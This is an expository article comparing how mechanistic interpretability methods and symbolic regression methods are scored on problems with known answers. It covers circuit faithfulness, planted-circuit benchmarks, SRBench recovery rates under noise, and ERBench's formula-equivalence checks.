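# Scoring Interpretability Methods on Models with Known Mechanisms: Lessons from Equation-Recovery Benchmarks

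## Tests with a known answer in equation discovery and in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the algorithm inside a trained neural network. Symbolic regression methods search for the formula behind a set of measurements. In both fields, a wrong answer can closely match everything a researcher has observed. One way to find out how far to trust these methods is to test them on problems with known answers. Researchers generate data from a formula they chose, or build a network that performs a computation they chose, and count how often a method finds that formula or computation.

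### Fitting a formula and recovering it

Suppose someone records the temperature of a cup of coffee for 35 minutes. Newton's law of cooling gives the temperature at time t as T(t) = R + (S − R)e⁻ᵏᵗ, where R is the room temperature, S is the starting temperature and k sets the speed of cooling. If k is 0.05 per minute, a cup that starts at 90 °C in a 20 °C room cools to about 32 °C in 35 minutes, then approaches 20 °C more and more slowly.

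Someone who did not know the law could instead fit a polynomial, a sum of powers of t with adjustable coefficients. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) plots this case. The polynomial fits the first 35 minutes with high accuracy but then drops below room temperature, which a cooling cup of coffee cannot do. It had to fail eventually because every non-constant polynomial goes to plus or minus infinity as t grows, while the cooling curve flattens out. The formula that PySR, a leading symbolic regression program, proposed for the same data was more accurate after 35 minutes.

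Polynomial regression fixes the shape of the formula in advance and adjusts only its coefficients, while symbolic regression also searches for the shape. Most programs store a candidate formula as an expression tree, with operators such as +, × and exp at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. The tree for the cooling law has a plus sign at the top. One branch is the constant R, and the other multiplies the constant S − R by the exponential of −k times t. Replacing exp with sin gives a different tree, but changing the value of k only changes a constant in the same tree. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) therefore treats each tree structure as a family of functions.

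The program has to get both the tree's shape and its constants right. *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) points out that a tree with the correct shape can score badly because its constants are off. Many programs therefore tune a tree's constants before scoring it. The number of possible trees grows at least exponentially with the number of operators, so trying them all is practical only for very short formulas.

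The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the formula's predictions account for. A perfect score is 1, and a good polynomial would come close to that over the first 35 minutes. Exact recovery is a stricter standard, which requires the program to return the cooling law itself or a provably equivalent formula. A program's recovery rate is the share of test problems on which it does this.

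Testing a formula on new data from outside the original range would expose the polynomial, but it cannot always distinguish a wrong formula from the right one. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000, less than 0.05%, so a little measurement noise hides it, even though the missing term may be the scientifically interesting part.

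### Looking for an algorithm inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its activations, and its weights determine how each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and the weights do not come with a description of it.

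Interpretability researchers look for two kinds of object inside a neural network. The first is a feature, a direction in the activations that stands for one concept or variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The survey adds that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour in a way that matches the concept. The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions.

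A circuit is a subset of the network's components, and the connections (edges) between them, that supposedly carries out some task. The most studied example is for indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in the language model GPT-2, built from attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. In outline, some heads detect that John occurs twice, others pass on a signal to suppress John, and a last group raises the score of whichever names remain.

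The evidence for a claim like this comes mostly from ablation. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input (resampling), and observes how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is" but replaces one component's activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. The experiment doesn't show where the model stores what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

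Researchers judge a whole circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output after they ablate everything outside it.

Sharkey and colleagues concede that, with an ordinary model, researchers often cannot tell a true explanation of a component from a merely plausible one, and they list interpretations that looked convincing but later turned out to be false. The same problem arises with small networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount how one team explained networks that had learned to combine permutations, and a later team, working under identical conditions, found a different kind of circuit in them.

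More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) tested the IOI circuit on inputs that the model itself gets wrong. If a circuit is how the model does the task, it should make the same mistakes. The circuit reproduced 14.2% of them. Restoring attention heads that it had left out raised this to 75.1% but lowered agreement on the correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Much like the polynomial, the original circuit was close to its target on the inputs people usually examine and far from it elsewhere. Zhang's test can show that a circuit is incomplete, but passing it would not show that the circuit is right. That would require knowing the algorithm the model had learned.

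### From known answers to unknown ones

Both fields assume that a method which recovers known answers is more likely to recover unknown ones. Kahlmeyer and colleagues state that the most credible algorithm for finding new laws is the one that most reliably finds known ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) reason similarly about circuits. A procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones in practice, and testing this requires some networks whose true circuits are known. The team therefore trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to contain circuits of their own choosing.

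The inference is only as reliable as the test problems are similar to the real ones. Kahlmeyer and colleagues show this with three symbolic regression programs that are themselves neural networks, trained on millions of made-up examples to translate data points into formulas. The programs could recover a function as simple as x² when the data points lay in the range familiar from training, but their success rate fell sharply when the points shifted outside it. In interpretability, Gupta and colleagues object to an earlier kind of test network, which a program compiles directly from a written algorithm. Most weights in such a network are zero, unlike in a trained network, and a method tuned on it may depend on that difference. Sharkey and colleagues worry more broadly that methods can succeed on small artificial models without ever working on the systems people care about.

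Failures on small planted networks probably generalize to large networks better than successes do. A method that cannot find a planted circuit in a small network that does one clean task is unlikely to do better in a large network that does thousands, unless it failed because of something peculiar to the planted network.

### How far the two tasks correspond

Some work already combines the two fields. For example, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) searches for circuits inside a transformer that performs symbolic regression. This section instead compares how the two fields score their methods. The formula in equation discovery corresponds to the circuit in a neural network, and the measurements correspond to the model's behaviour on a sample of inputs.

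Noise in the data has a looser counterpart in neural networks. Kahlmeyer and colleagues write each measurement as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true formula and ε is a random error. A network's activations contain no such error, since the same input always gives the same activations. But the researcher's sample of prompts, replacement inputs for ablation, and random seeds for the search does vary, and as with noise, several different answers may fit about equally well. Barez and colleagues therefore want circuits tested across seeds and across paraphrases of the same prompt, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that without checks across seeds, a reported circuit may be one of several equally plausible ones. More data reduces both kinds of error. Agreement between seeds is less reassuring, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

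R² and faithfulness match more closely. Let E be a formula's total squared error and E₀ the squared error from always guessing the average. Then

R² = (E₀ − E) / E₀,

which is 0 for a formula no better than the average and 1 for a perfect one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer over another, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it restores none of the full network's preference and 1 if it restores all of it.

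However, faithfulness can exceed 1, while R² cannot. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits that handle grammatically misleading sentences. The second circuit's preference, measured from the ablated baseline, was about three and a half times the full model's, so the circuit imitated the model poorly despite its high score. Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, seemingly reasonable changes in procedure often altered the score significantly.

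Neither number measures recovery. Mueller and colleagues note that when the true circuit is known, one can instead compute precision, the share of the returned edges that belong to the circuit, and recall, the share of the circuit's edges that the method returned. These are the closest measures to a recovery rate, but they can count a circuit as partly right, while exact recovery counts a formula as either right or wrong.

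### Where the correspondence breaks down

An equation-discovery program has only data. The program that receives the coffee temperatures, for example, cannot switch off evaporation. A researcher interpreting a neural network has the entire network, can run it on any input, and can change any activation partway through and let the computation continue. Such experiments can in principle distinguish between explanations that fit the inputs and outputs equally well. However, replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the conditions in which the circuit's own parts operate, as Geng, Zhang and Ye argue in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026).

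Equation discovery typically takes its variables as given, as *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) observes. For example, the data may have labelled columns for time and temperature. The variables inside a neural network are unlabelled, so the interpreter also has to find the features, which is a large part of the work.

Formulas have rules for deciding whether two of them are equal. Anyone can check that 2(x + 1) equals 2x + 2, and a computer algebra system, software that manipulates formulas by rule, can often do the same for much longer expressions. Researchers have not agreed on comparable rules for circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) state that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation, and they propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation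 without one. They make altered copies of each model by changing parts that play no role in the task. The two models count as sharing an interpretation if each model's internal activations resemble the other's as much as they resemble those of its own copies.

They tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and produced 100 network variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The test evidently detects real differences between algorithms, but it gives a degree of similarity,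 whereas two formulas are either algebraically equal or not.

The last difference is that a mechanism can have several true descriptions at different levels of detail. The standard example is modular addition, in which 5 + 7 on a twelve-hour clock gives 0. Small networks that learn it place each number on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two ways they then compute the sum. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, which gives the point on the circle that represents the sum. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The direction of that point depends only on the sum, except that it may be flipped to the opposite side. The network can handle the flip by taking absolute values, without multiplying inputs. Both algorithms can occur in a single network.

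These are two different algorithms at the level of individual operations, but McCracken and colleagues argue that they are the same algorithm at a higher level. In both, groups of neurons respond to bands of near-equivalent answers that include the correct one, and overlaying a modest number of these bands singles out the correct answer. Neither description is false, and Barez and colleagues still list it as an open question whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description at all.

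This complicates scoring. If the planted mechanism is the clock and a method returns the more abstract account, the answer is true but less detailed than the key, so someone must decide beforehand which level of detail earns a point. Planting a mechanism forces that decision. In InterpBench, the units are whole attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (the layers that process each word position separately), so the key is exact for those units but doesn't cover the individual directions inside them.

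## SRBench: counting exactly recovered equations under noise

An equation-discovery benchmark also needs a rule for how closely an answer must match the correct equation. The most widely used rule comes from SRBench, which La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues introduced in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). They complained that papers often tested new methods on a few easy problems and compared them only with basic programs of a kind nearly thirty years old. Other papers named the commercial program Eureqa as the one to beat, but its closed code prevented a controlled comparison. SRBench ran 14 symbolic regression methods on the same problems under the same limits, with public code and results.

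### The problems and the noise

SRBench includes 122 datasets without a known formula, on which the researchers could measure only accuracy, formula size and running time. Of the other 130 problems, which have known equations, 116 come from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 14 from seven systems in a textbook by the mathematician Steven Strogatz. Each Strogatz system has two quantities that change over time, and the task is to find a formula for one quantity's rate of change from the current values of both. In a model of two competing species, for example, the formula for the first species is 3x − 2xy − x².

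Ten of the 14 methods use genetic programming. They keep a population of expression trees, make new trees by altering and recombining old ones, and discard those that do badly. AI Feynman first tries polynomials and a brute-force search. If those fail, it trains a neural network on the data and uses it to look for symmetries that split the problem into simpler ones. Deep Symbolic Regression (DSR) trains a neural network to propose formulas and rewards it for those that fit best.

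Each method had ten trials per problem at each noise level, each with a new random seed and a new split of the data into 75% for training and 25% for testing. A run could last for one million evaluations of candidate formulas or 8 hours. La Cava and colleagues made sure every method had the operators the problems required, and dropped three problems with inverse sines or cosines, which most methods lacked. Someone studying an unknown law cannot be sure of having the right operators, so the recovery rates are probably optimistic even for problems of this kind.

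The noise affects only the target, y, and leaves the inputs exact. For a noise level γ, the benchmark adds to each value a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

σ = γ √((1/N) Σ yᵢ²).

The square root is the target's root mean square (RMS), a measure of its typical size. La Cava and colleagues used γ = 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so at the highest level the typical error is 10% of that size.

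### When a formula counts as recovered

Let φ* be the true formula and φ̂ the one that a method returns. La Cava and colleagues call φ̂ a symbolic solution if it does not reduce to a constant and if, for some constants a and b, either

φ* − φ̂ = a, or φ*/φ̂ = b with b ≠ 0.

SymPy, a computer algebra system, simplifies the formulas before the comparison. It does not always reduce equal formulas to the same form, so the count can be too low.

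The first condition accepts answers that are off by a fixed amount. If the true formula for the cooling coffee is 20 + 70e^(−0.05t), an answer of 25 + 70e^(−0.05t) passes, although its final temperature is five degrees too high. The second condition accepts answers that are off by a fixed factor, such as mv² for the kinetic energy ½mv². In both cases, someone with the data could repair the formula by refitting one constant. However, an answer with both errors, such as 25 + 140e^(−0.05t), fails because neither its difference from the true formula nor its ratio to it is constant. An answer with the wrong cooling rate also fails, because the rate changes the curve's shape.

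Excluding constant answers and requiring b ≠ 0 both guard against errors when the answer is zero. An answer of zero makes the ratio undefined, and a program that divided the other way round would get 0, which is a constant. If the true formula varies, any other constant answer would fail even without these rules, because subtracting a constant from the formula or dividing it by a nonzero constant leaves it varying.

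This criterion is a little looser than exact recovery, and a formula can meet it while fitting the data badly. For example, twice the true formula passes, but its R² is at most 0. Its error at each point is as large as the target itself, and the sum of the squared targets is at least as large as the sum of their squared deviations from the mean.

The criterion is strict in other respects. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues object in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) that a formula with one wrong term gets the same score as one that is wrong throughout. They also report a normalized edit distance, which measures how much an answer would have to change to match the true formula. This distance is more informative about near misses, but it does not replace the recovery rate, because a formula with one wrong term may still describe the wrong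 law.

### Recovery rates and accurate fits

La Cava and colleagues also counted "accuracy solutions", formulas with an R² above 0.999 on the test data, which they describe as a weaker notion of a solution. The table gives SRBench's published results, in percentages, for eight methods on the Feynman problems, as Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan list them in *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026).

| Method | Recovered, no noise | Recovered, γ = 0.001 | Recovered, γ = 0.01 | Recovered, γ = 0.1 | R² above 0.999, no noise |
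|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 55.8 | 33.1 | 13.0 | 0.7 | 77.4 |
| AFP_FE | 27.0 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 57.2 |
| GP-GOMEA | 26.8 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 70.9 |
| DSR | 19.7 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 16.8 | 22.6 |
| Operon | 16.6 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 85.2 |
| gplearn | 16.3 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 30.7 |
| SBP-GP | 12.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.2 |
| MRGP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.9 |

The rankings by accuracy and by equations recovered differ even without noise. MRGP has the most accurate fits of all 14 methods but never recovers an equation. It fits a weighted sum of all the parts of each candidate formula, which makes it very flexible, but the result rarely has the form of a physical law. Operon, a genetic programming system that tunes its constants by least squares, is second in accuracy but recovers only one equation in six. It was also the most accurate method on the datasets without a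 known formula, where it beat standard machine learning methods. A researcher who chose a method by its accuracy on those datasets would therefore have picked one that seldom recovers the equation.

DSR, by contrast, ranks twelfth of the 14 methods on accurate fits, but sixth on recovery without noise and first on recovery at γ = 0.1, just ahead of gplearn, a traditional genetic programming system. AI Feynman, the clear leader in recovery without noise, drops to 0.7% at that noise level.

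AI Feynman's lead also depends on the source of the problems. On the Strogatz problems without noise, it recovers 27.1%, slightly less than GP-GOMEA's 29.5%, and La Cava and colleagues found few significant differences among the top ten methods there. AI Feynman's creators assembled the Feynman problems and proposed them in the same paper as the program, which looks for properties typical of physics equations.

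Noise generally reduces exact recovery much more than it reduces accurate fits. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) collects the published rates for five methods over all 130 problems, with R² measured against the noise-free target. At γ = 0.01, Operon still fits 85% of the problems, the same as without noise, but its recovery rate on the Feynman problems drops from 16.6% to 2.1%. SBP-GP fits 74% and recovers none. At γ = 0.1, Operon fits 68% and GP-GOMEA 67%, though they recover almost nothing. For two methods, however, the fit rate also falls sharply between the two highest noise levels, from 69% to 12% for AI Feynman and from 83% to 3% for MRGP.

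*EditSR* (2026) also found that the recovery rates of Operon, GP-GOMEA and AI Feynman start high and drop as noise increases.

### Why noise hurts recovery more than fit

One reason is that a wrong formula can still fit accurately. Measured against noise-free data, R² exceeds 0.999 whenever a formula's root-mean-square error is below about 3.2% of the standard deviation of the true values, and many wrong formulas meet that threshold. To count as recovered, a formula can differ from the true one only by a constant offset or factor.

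Noise also changes which formula looks best during the search. Without noise, the true formula has zero training error, which no other formula can beat. With noise, a formula with extra terms can have a lower training error than the true one by fitting some of the noise. Each unnecessary constant lowers the sum of squared training errors by about σ² on average, so a program that only minimizes error will keep adding constants.

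Those needless constants do little harm to the predictions, although a single spurious term is usually enough to prevent recovery. When the terms are fixed in advance and only their coefficients need fitting, p constants fitted to N points add an average squared error of pσ²/N. SRBench gave methods at most 10,000 training points. With 20 constants, γ = 0.1 and all 10,000 points, the added error is 20 × 0.01/10,000 = 0.002% of the target's mean square. If the target's variance is about as large as its mean square, R² is still 0.99998. A program that also searches for terms to match the noise will have a larger error, but the error can grow much larger before R² falls below 0.999.

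A formula of the right shape can still fail because of its constants. According to Irwin and colleagues, SRBench's scoring code rounds constants to three decimals, so it ignores errors below 0.0005. With 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, a fitted constant near 1 is typically off by about 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001. This error doesn't matter if the constant multiplies the whole formula, but the answer fails if the constant is inside an exponential or a sine.

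*Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that the recovery rates of PySR and GP-GOMEA fell to nearly zero once the data contained noise, while DSR's declined gradually. The paper suggests that genetic programming overfits because it relies so heavily on fitting error. This can't be the whole explanation, because DSR's reward also measures fit, and gplearn, which also selects formulas by their error, is almost unaffected by noise in SRBench. *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation* (2024) reports that the recovery rate of another evolutionary method, gene expression programming, fell only from 30.84% without noise to 28.19% at γ = 0.1. How much freedom a method has to fit noise may matter more. Gplearn has little because it does not optimize its constants. It probably recovers only the easier equations, but it can recover most of those at any noise level.

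Gao and colleagues question whether recovery is the right goal at all. For any formula f in one variable and any training points x₁, …, xₙ, the formula

f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

gives the same values at every training point, whatever the constant c. So even perfect data never single out one formula, and they conclude that a discovered formula need not be the true one as long as it is accurate within the range of the data and consistent with established theory. The algebra is right, but it shows only that a method needs some further preference, usually for short formulas. The recovery rates suggest that such preferences do often lead to the true equation. The proposed standard suits someone who wants predictions within a known range. It would not help someone choose between Operon and AI Feynman for finding a law.

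### Newer methods and the word "recovery"

Several recent papers describe accurate fits in language that suggests the equation was recovered. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) introduces Brush, a genetic programming system that can put if-then rules anywhere in a formula. The paper reports accurate solutions in 84.1% of cases without noise and 83.6% at the highest noise level, where "accurate" means an R² above 0.99. At SRBench's threshold of 0.999, the rate is a little over half at every noise level.

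Aldeia and colleagues acknowledge that parts of Brush's model form may prevent exact recovery. Its models can include if-then rules, which most physics equations don't contain. Brush also attaches fitted weights to variables, so x − y might come back as 1.004x − 0.997y, which fits very well but fails SRBench's test. They still conclude that Brush "successfully recovers approximately half of all Feynman and Strogatz equations". Operon fits 85.2% of the Feynman problems but recovers 16.6%, so Brush's fit rate is weak evidence of how many equations it recovers.

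Otte, Franke and Hutter do something similar in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026). Their model reaches an R² above 0.999 on 99.3% of the Strogatz problems without noise, and they label the chart of these results "ground-truth recovery".

Irwin and colleagues scored their program, Vitrify Exact Learning, with SRBench's own code. Without noise, it recovers 74.1% of the Feynman problems and all 14 Strogatz problems, by far the highest rates in SRBench's table. The program looks for a differential equation that the unknown function satisfies, turns the fitted coefficients into exact numbers, and tests the result on data it has not used. Its Feynman rate falls to 0.9% at a noise level of γ = 0.001 and to zero at γ = 0.1. The program can handle noise only in problems with one variable, and all but one of SRBench's problems have more.

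Vitrify fails differently from Operon, though. It returned no formula in 325 of its 390 runs with noise, whereas Operon returns a formula that fits well but is usually wrong. Both count equally as failures in a recovery rate, even though a scientist would much rather have no formula than a convincing wrong one.

Noise lowers recovery rates less for methods that use large language models. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose formulas and give reasons for them. On 120 Feynman problems, the system recovered 82.5% without noise and 71.7% at γ = 0.1, compared with 48.3% and 25.8% for PySR. However, the language models were given the names and units of the variables, so they may have recognized some textbook equations.

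Mao, Liu and colleagues removed those names in *LegoSR* (2026). Their language-model agent chooses among existing equation-discovery programs, adjusts their settings and combines partial results from failed searches. Although *Call for Action* (2025) had already argued for a revised SRBench, *LegoSR* kept the 2021 criterion for its 134 algebraic problems (120 Feynman equations and the 14 from Strogatz). It also required R² to exceed 0.5, which rules out answers such as twice the true formula.

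The agent recovered 65 of the 134 equations without noise (48.5%), 67 with 1% noise (50.0%) and 61 with 5% noise (45.5%). Five conventional programs with expert-chosen settings recovered 70, 68 and 65, counting each equation that at least one of them recovered. A simpler agent with the same language model and tools, but without LegoSR's guidance and its record of past searches, recovered 67, 65 and 59, so these additions made little difference on this set of problems.

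It helped more with differential equations, where a program must first estimate rates of change from noisy measurements. On 40 ordinary differential equations, LegoSR's recovery rate fell from 77.5% without noise to 50.0% at 1% noise and 42.5% at 5%, while the simpler agent's fell from 72.5% to 42.5% and 37.5%. For these equations, an answer also had to match the true rate of change to within 5%.

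These rates are not directly comparable with those of 2021, because Mao and colleagues count an equation as recovered if any of three runs finds it, while SRBench averages over all runs. GP-GOMEA, for example, succeeded in 27% of SRBench runs over all 130 problems without noise. If Mao and colleagues' rule were applied, a method with that success rate would score 27% if it always solved the same problems, and up to 61% if its successes were spread evenly over all of them.

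### What "10% noise" means

The noise levels may not match either. SRBench scales the noise by the target's RMS, but Song and colleagues scale it by the standard deviation, while stating that they follow SRBench. The two are related by

RMS² = (average)² + (standard deviation)²,

so they agree only when the target averages zero. For a target with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, γ = 0.1 means a typical error of about 1 under SRBench's definition, as large as the variation that the formula has to explain. Under the other definition, the typical error is 0.1. The same γ therefore never means more noise in Song and colleagues' tests than in SRBench, and can mean much less.

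Mao and colleagues use both definitions, the RMS for algebraic problems and the standard deviation for differential equations. Matsubara and colleagues also say they follow SRBench, but their printed formula takes the square root of the average target without squaring the values first. That is probably a misprint, since the average can be negative.

The choice between RMS and standard deviation may matter less on the Feynman problems than the example suggests. In Song and colleagues' tests, AI Feynman recovered 53.3%, 33.3%, 13.3% and 0.8% of the equations at SRBench's four values of γ. Each rate was within three percentage points of AI Feynman's published SRBench rate at the same γ.

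## ERBench: deciding whether two formulas are the same

A benchmark computes a recovery rate by checking whether each answer equals the true formula. SRBench uses SymPy for this check, which sometimes fails to identify a correct answer. Better software can reduce such mistakes but can't eliminate them. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, even if they contain only one variable and a few functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values.

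### Why no program can always tell

The proof turns a question about whole numbers into a question about formulas. Take a polynomial with integer coefficients, such as p = m³ − n² − 2, and ask whether it is zero for any whole numbers m and n. Here it is, because 27 − 25 − 2 = 0. But no algorithm can answer this question for every polynomial. (Mathematicians only finished proving that in 1970, so Richardson worked with a slightly wider class of equations.)

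In a formula, m and n can be any real numbers, but sin(πm) is zero only when m is a whole number. The sum

p² + sin²(πm) + sin²(πn)

therefore reaches zero exactly when the polynomial has a whole-number solution. Multiplying the terms by suitable factors gives a formula G that still reaches zero if there is a solution, but stays above 1 everywhere if there is none. Now compare |G − 1| with G − 1. They are the same function if G stays above 1, and they differ wherever G falls below 1. A program that could always tell whether two formulas are equal could therefore also tell which polynomials have whole-number solutions, which is impossible.

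Benchmark formulas rarely look like this. For polynomials and their ratios, multiplying everything out is enough to decide whether two formulas are the same. The SymPy tutorial says that the library's simplification function is not infallible but works quite well for most common expressions. Most false negatives (correct answers that the check rejects) probably have more mundane causes, such as time limits and decimal constants.

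Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, lists several pairs of formulas that SRBench's check reportedly fails to match. One pair amounts to

v₁/(1 − v₂/c) and c·v₁/(c − v₂),

where c is the speed of light. These are equal, but a symbolic regression program returns decimals. The first formula contains 3.3356 × 10⁻⁹ in place of 1/c, and the second contains 2.9979 × 10⁸ in place of c. The product of those two numbers is 0.99998, not 1. Software that treats the printed decimals as exact is right to call the formulas different, although any physicist would call them the same. More digits make the mismatch smaller, but fitted constants seldom agree to the last digit.

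### ERBench's two checks

Kahlmeyer and colleagues released ERBench in June 2026, with 10,000 public formulas for development and a hidden test set of 1,000. Like SRBench, it accepts an answer that differs from the truth only by a constant offset or a constant factor. They describe two ways to check this, one of which should underestimate the recovery rate and the other overestimate it.

The symbolic check uses SymPy to try to reduce the difference or the ratio of the two formulas to a constant. It applies several strategies in turn, including multiplying out brackets and using trigonometric identities. If SymPy can't prove the formulas equivalent, the check counts the answer as a failure, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on the true one.

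The numerical check evaluates both formulas at 1,000 random points, with every variable between −100 and 100. The answer passes if the difference or the ratio between the two formulas' values is the same at every point, up to rounding error. SymPy's *Development Tips* recommends a similar fallback when simplification fails. Two different formulas could happen to agree at every point tested, so Kahlmeyer and colleagues treat the pass rate as an upper bound.

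Suppose the true formula is (x + y)z. The answer xz + yz passes both checks. So does (x + y)z + 3, because of the rule about constants. The answer (x + y)z + 0.001 sin x fails because the extra term varies, even though it is too small to see on a plot. The answer (x + y) + z also fails, because it is a different law.

The numerical check can go wrong in both directions. It can pass a wrong formula, such as one that differs from the truth by an added exp(−x² − y² − z²). This term equals 1 at the origin but drops below 10⁻¹⁶ about six units away, and a ball of that radius fills only about 0.01% of the cube from which the check draws its 1,000 points. All of the points would miss the ball about nine times in ten. The check can also reject a formula that should pass, such as eˣ + 3 when the truth is eˣ. At x = 40, eˣ is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits,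 so it loses the 3. The computed difference is then 3 at some points and 0 at others, and the formula fails. Because formulas that should pass can fail, the numerical rate is not strictly an upper bound.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues report no difference between the two bounds, and ERBench now uses only the numerical check, which takes 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 2.55 for the symbolic check. However, their appendix shows that the test behind this decision was easy. For each Feynman formula, they made an equivalent formula with SymPy's own rewriting functions, such as expand and factor, and a non-equivalent one by replacing one variable x₀ with x₀ + 1. Both checks classified every pair correctly.

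SymPy is good at undoing its own rewrites. The equal pairs included none of the long formulas full of fitted decimals that symbolic regression programs return, and the unequal pairs included no near misses like the sine term above. The test shows that both checks work on clean algebra, but it gives little evidence of how often they would disagree on real answers.

### Accuracy as a substitute

Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2026), in *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They were testing a new way to fit constants in genetic programming, in which each candidate formula is fitted separately on five subsets of the data and the resulting constants are averaged. They first tried SRBench's type of check but abandoned it after seeing "too many false negatives". They now count an equation as recovered if its R² exceeds 0.99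 on noise-free test data.

The two findings are compatible, because Billa and colleagues were checking the output of a real search. They blame SymPy-like software for failing to reduce equivalent formulas to a common form. Their training data were also noisy, so even a perfect algebra system would probably have rejected some formulas of the right shape because their constants were slightly off.

Their substitute, however, accepts formulas with the wrong structure. One of their five test functions is

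2.5x₁⁴ − 1.3x₁³ + 0.5x₂² − 1.7x₂,

with both variables uniform between −3 and 3. The terms in x₁ have a variance of about 3,092, and the terms in x₂ have a variance of about 10.5. An answer that gets the x₁ terms right and replaces everything else with its average of 1.5 therefore has

R² = 1 − 10.5/3,102 ≈ 0.997.

The formula counts as recovered, although x₂ has no effect in it. A stricter threshold would help only partly, because replacing just the 0.5x₂² term with its average gives an R² of 0.9994, which passes even SRBench's accuracy threshold of 0.999.

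Billa and colleagues report that their method's advantage is concentrated on this function and one other polynomial. All the methods were scored against the same threshold, so the comparison is a fair test of accuracy, but the success counts don't show how many laws each method found.

Matsubara and colleagues had already shown how accurate formulas can involve the wrong variables. Their benchmark, SRSD, reworks 120 Feynman problems to resemble real experiments. In the original data, most variables, including the speed of light, range from 1 to 5, so the friction law F = μN and the electric force law F = qE become the same problem, the product of two numbers between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the original problems have at least one such duplicate. SRSD sets physical constants to their real values and gives each variable a plausible range. A second set of 120 datasets adds one to three irrelevant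 variables to each problem.

On that second set, DSR's formulas often reached an R² above 0.999, but about 45% of those accurate formulas used at least one irrelevant variable. The figure was 100% for E2E, a transformer pretrained to translate data into formulas, and zero for PySR. An R² threshold doesn't detect irrelevant variables. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) and other recent papers still report SRBench's symbolic check on SRSD alongside accuracy.

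### Answer lists, language-model judges and tiers

Martinek tries to make a benchmark accept any sensible form of the right answer by giving each SRSD problem a list of acceptable forms. The list for one formula with a cosine has eight entries, one of which replaces the cosine with a sine shifted by 1.5708, approximately π/2.

ERBench checks the best formulas so far about every 15 seconds during a search. If one has a relative error below 0.000001% on test data, the benchmark simplifies it with SymPy, rounds its constants to five significant digits and looks for it on the list of valid forms. A match ends the search. The benchmark saves promising formulas that aren't on the list, and a person later inspects them and adds the valid ones. A valid form must be algebraically equivalent to the true formula and have at most 20% more operators and operands than the true formula has after simplification.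 A correct formula that is too long therefore fails, whereas SRBench would accept it at any length if SymPy could prove it equivalent.

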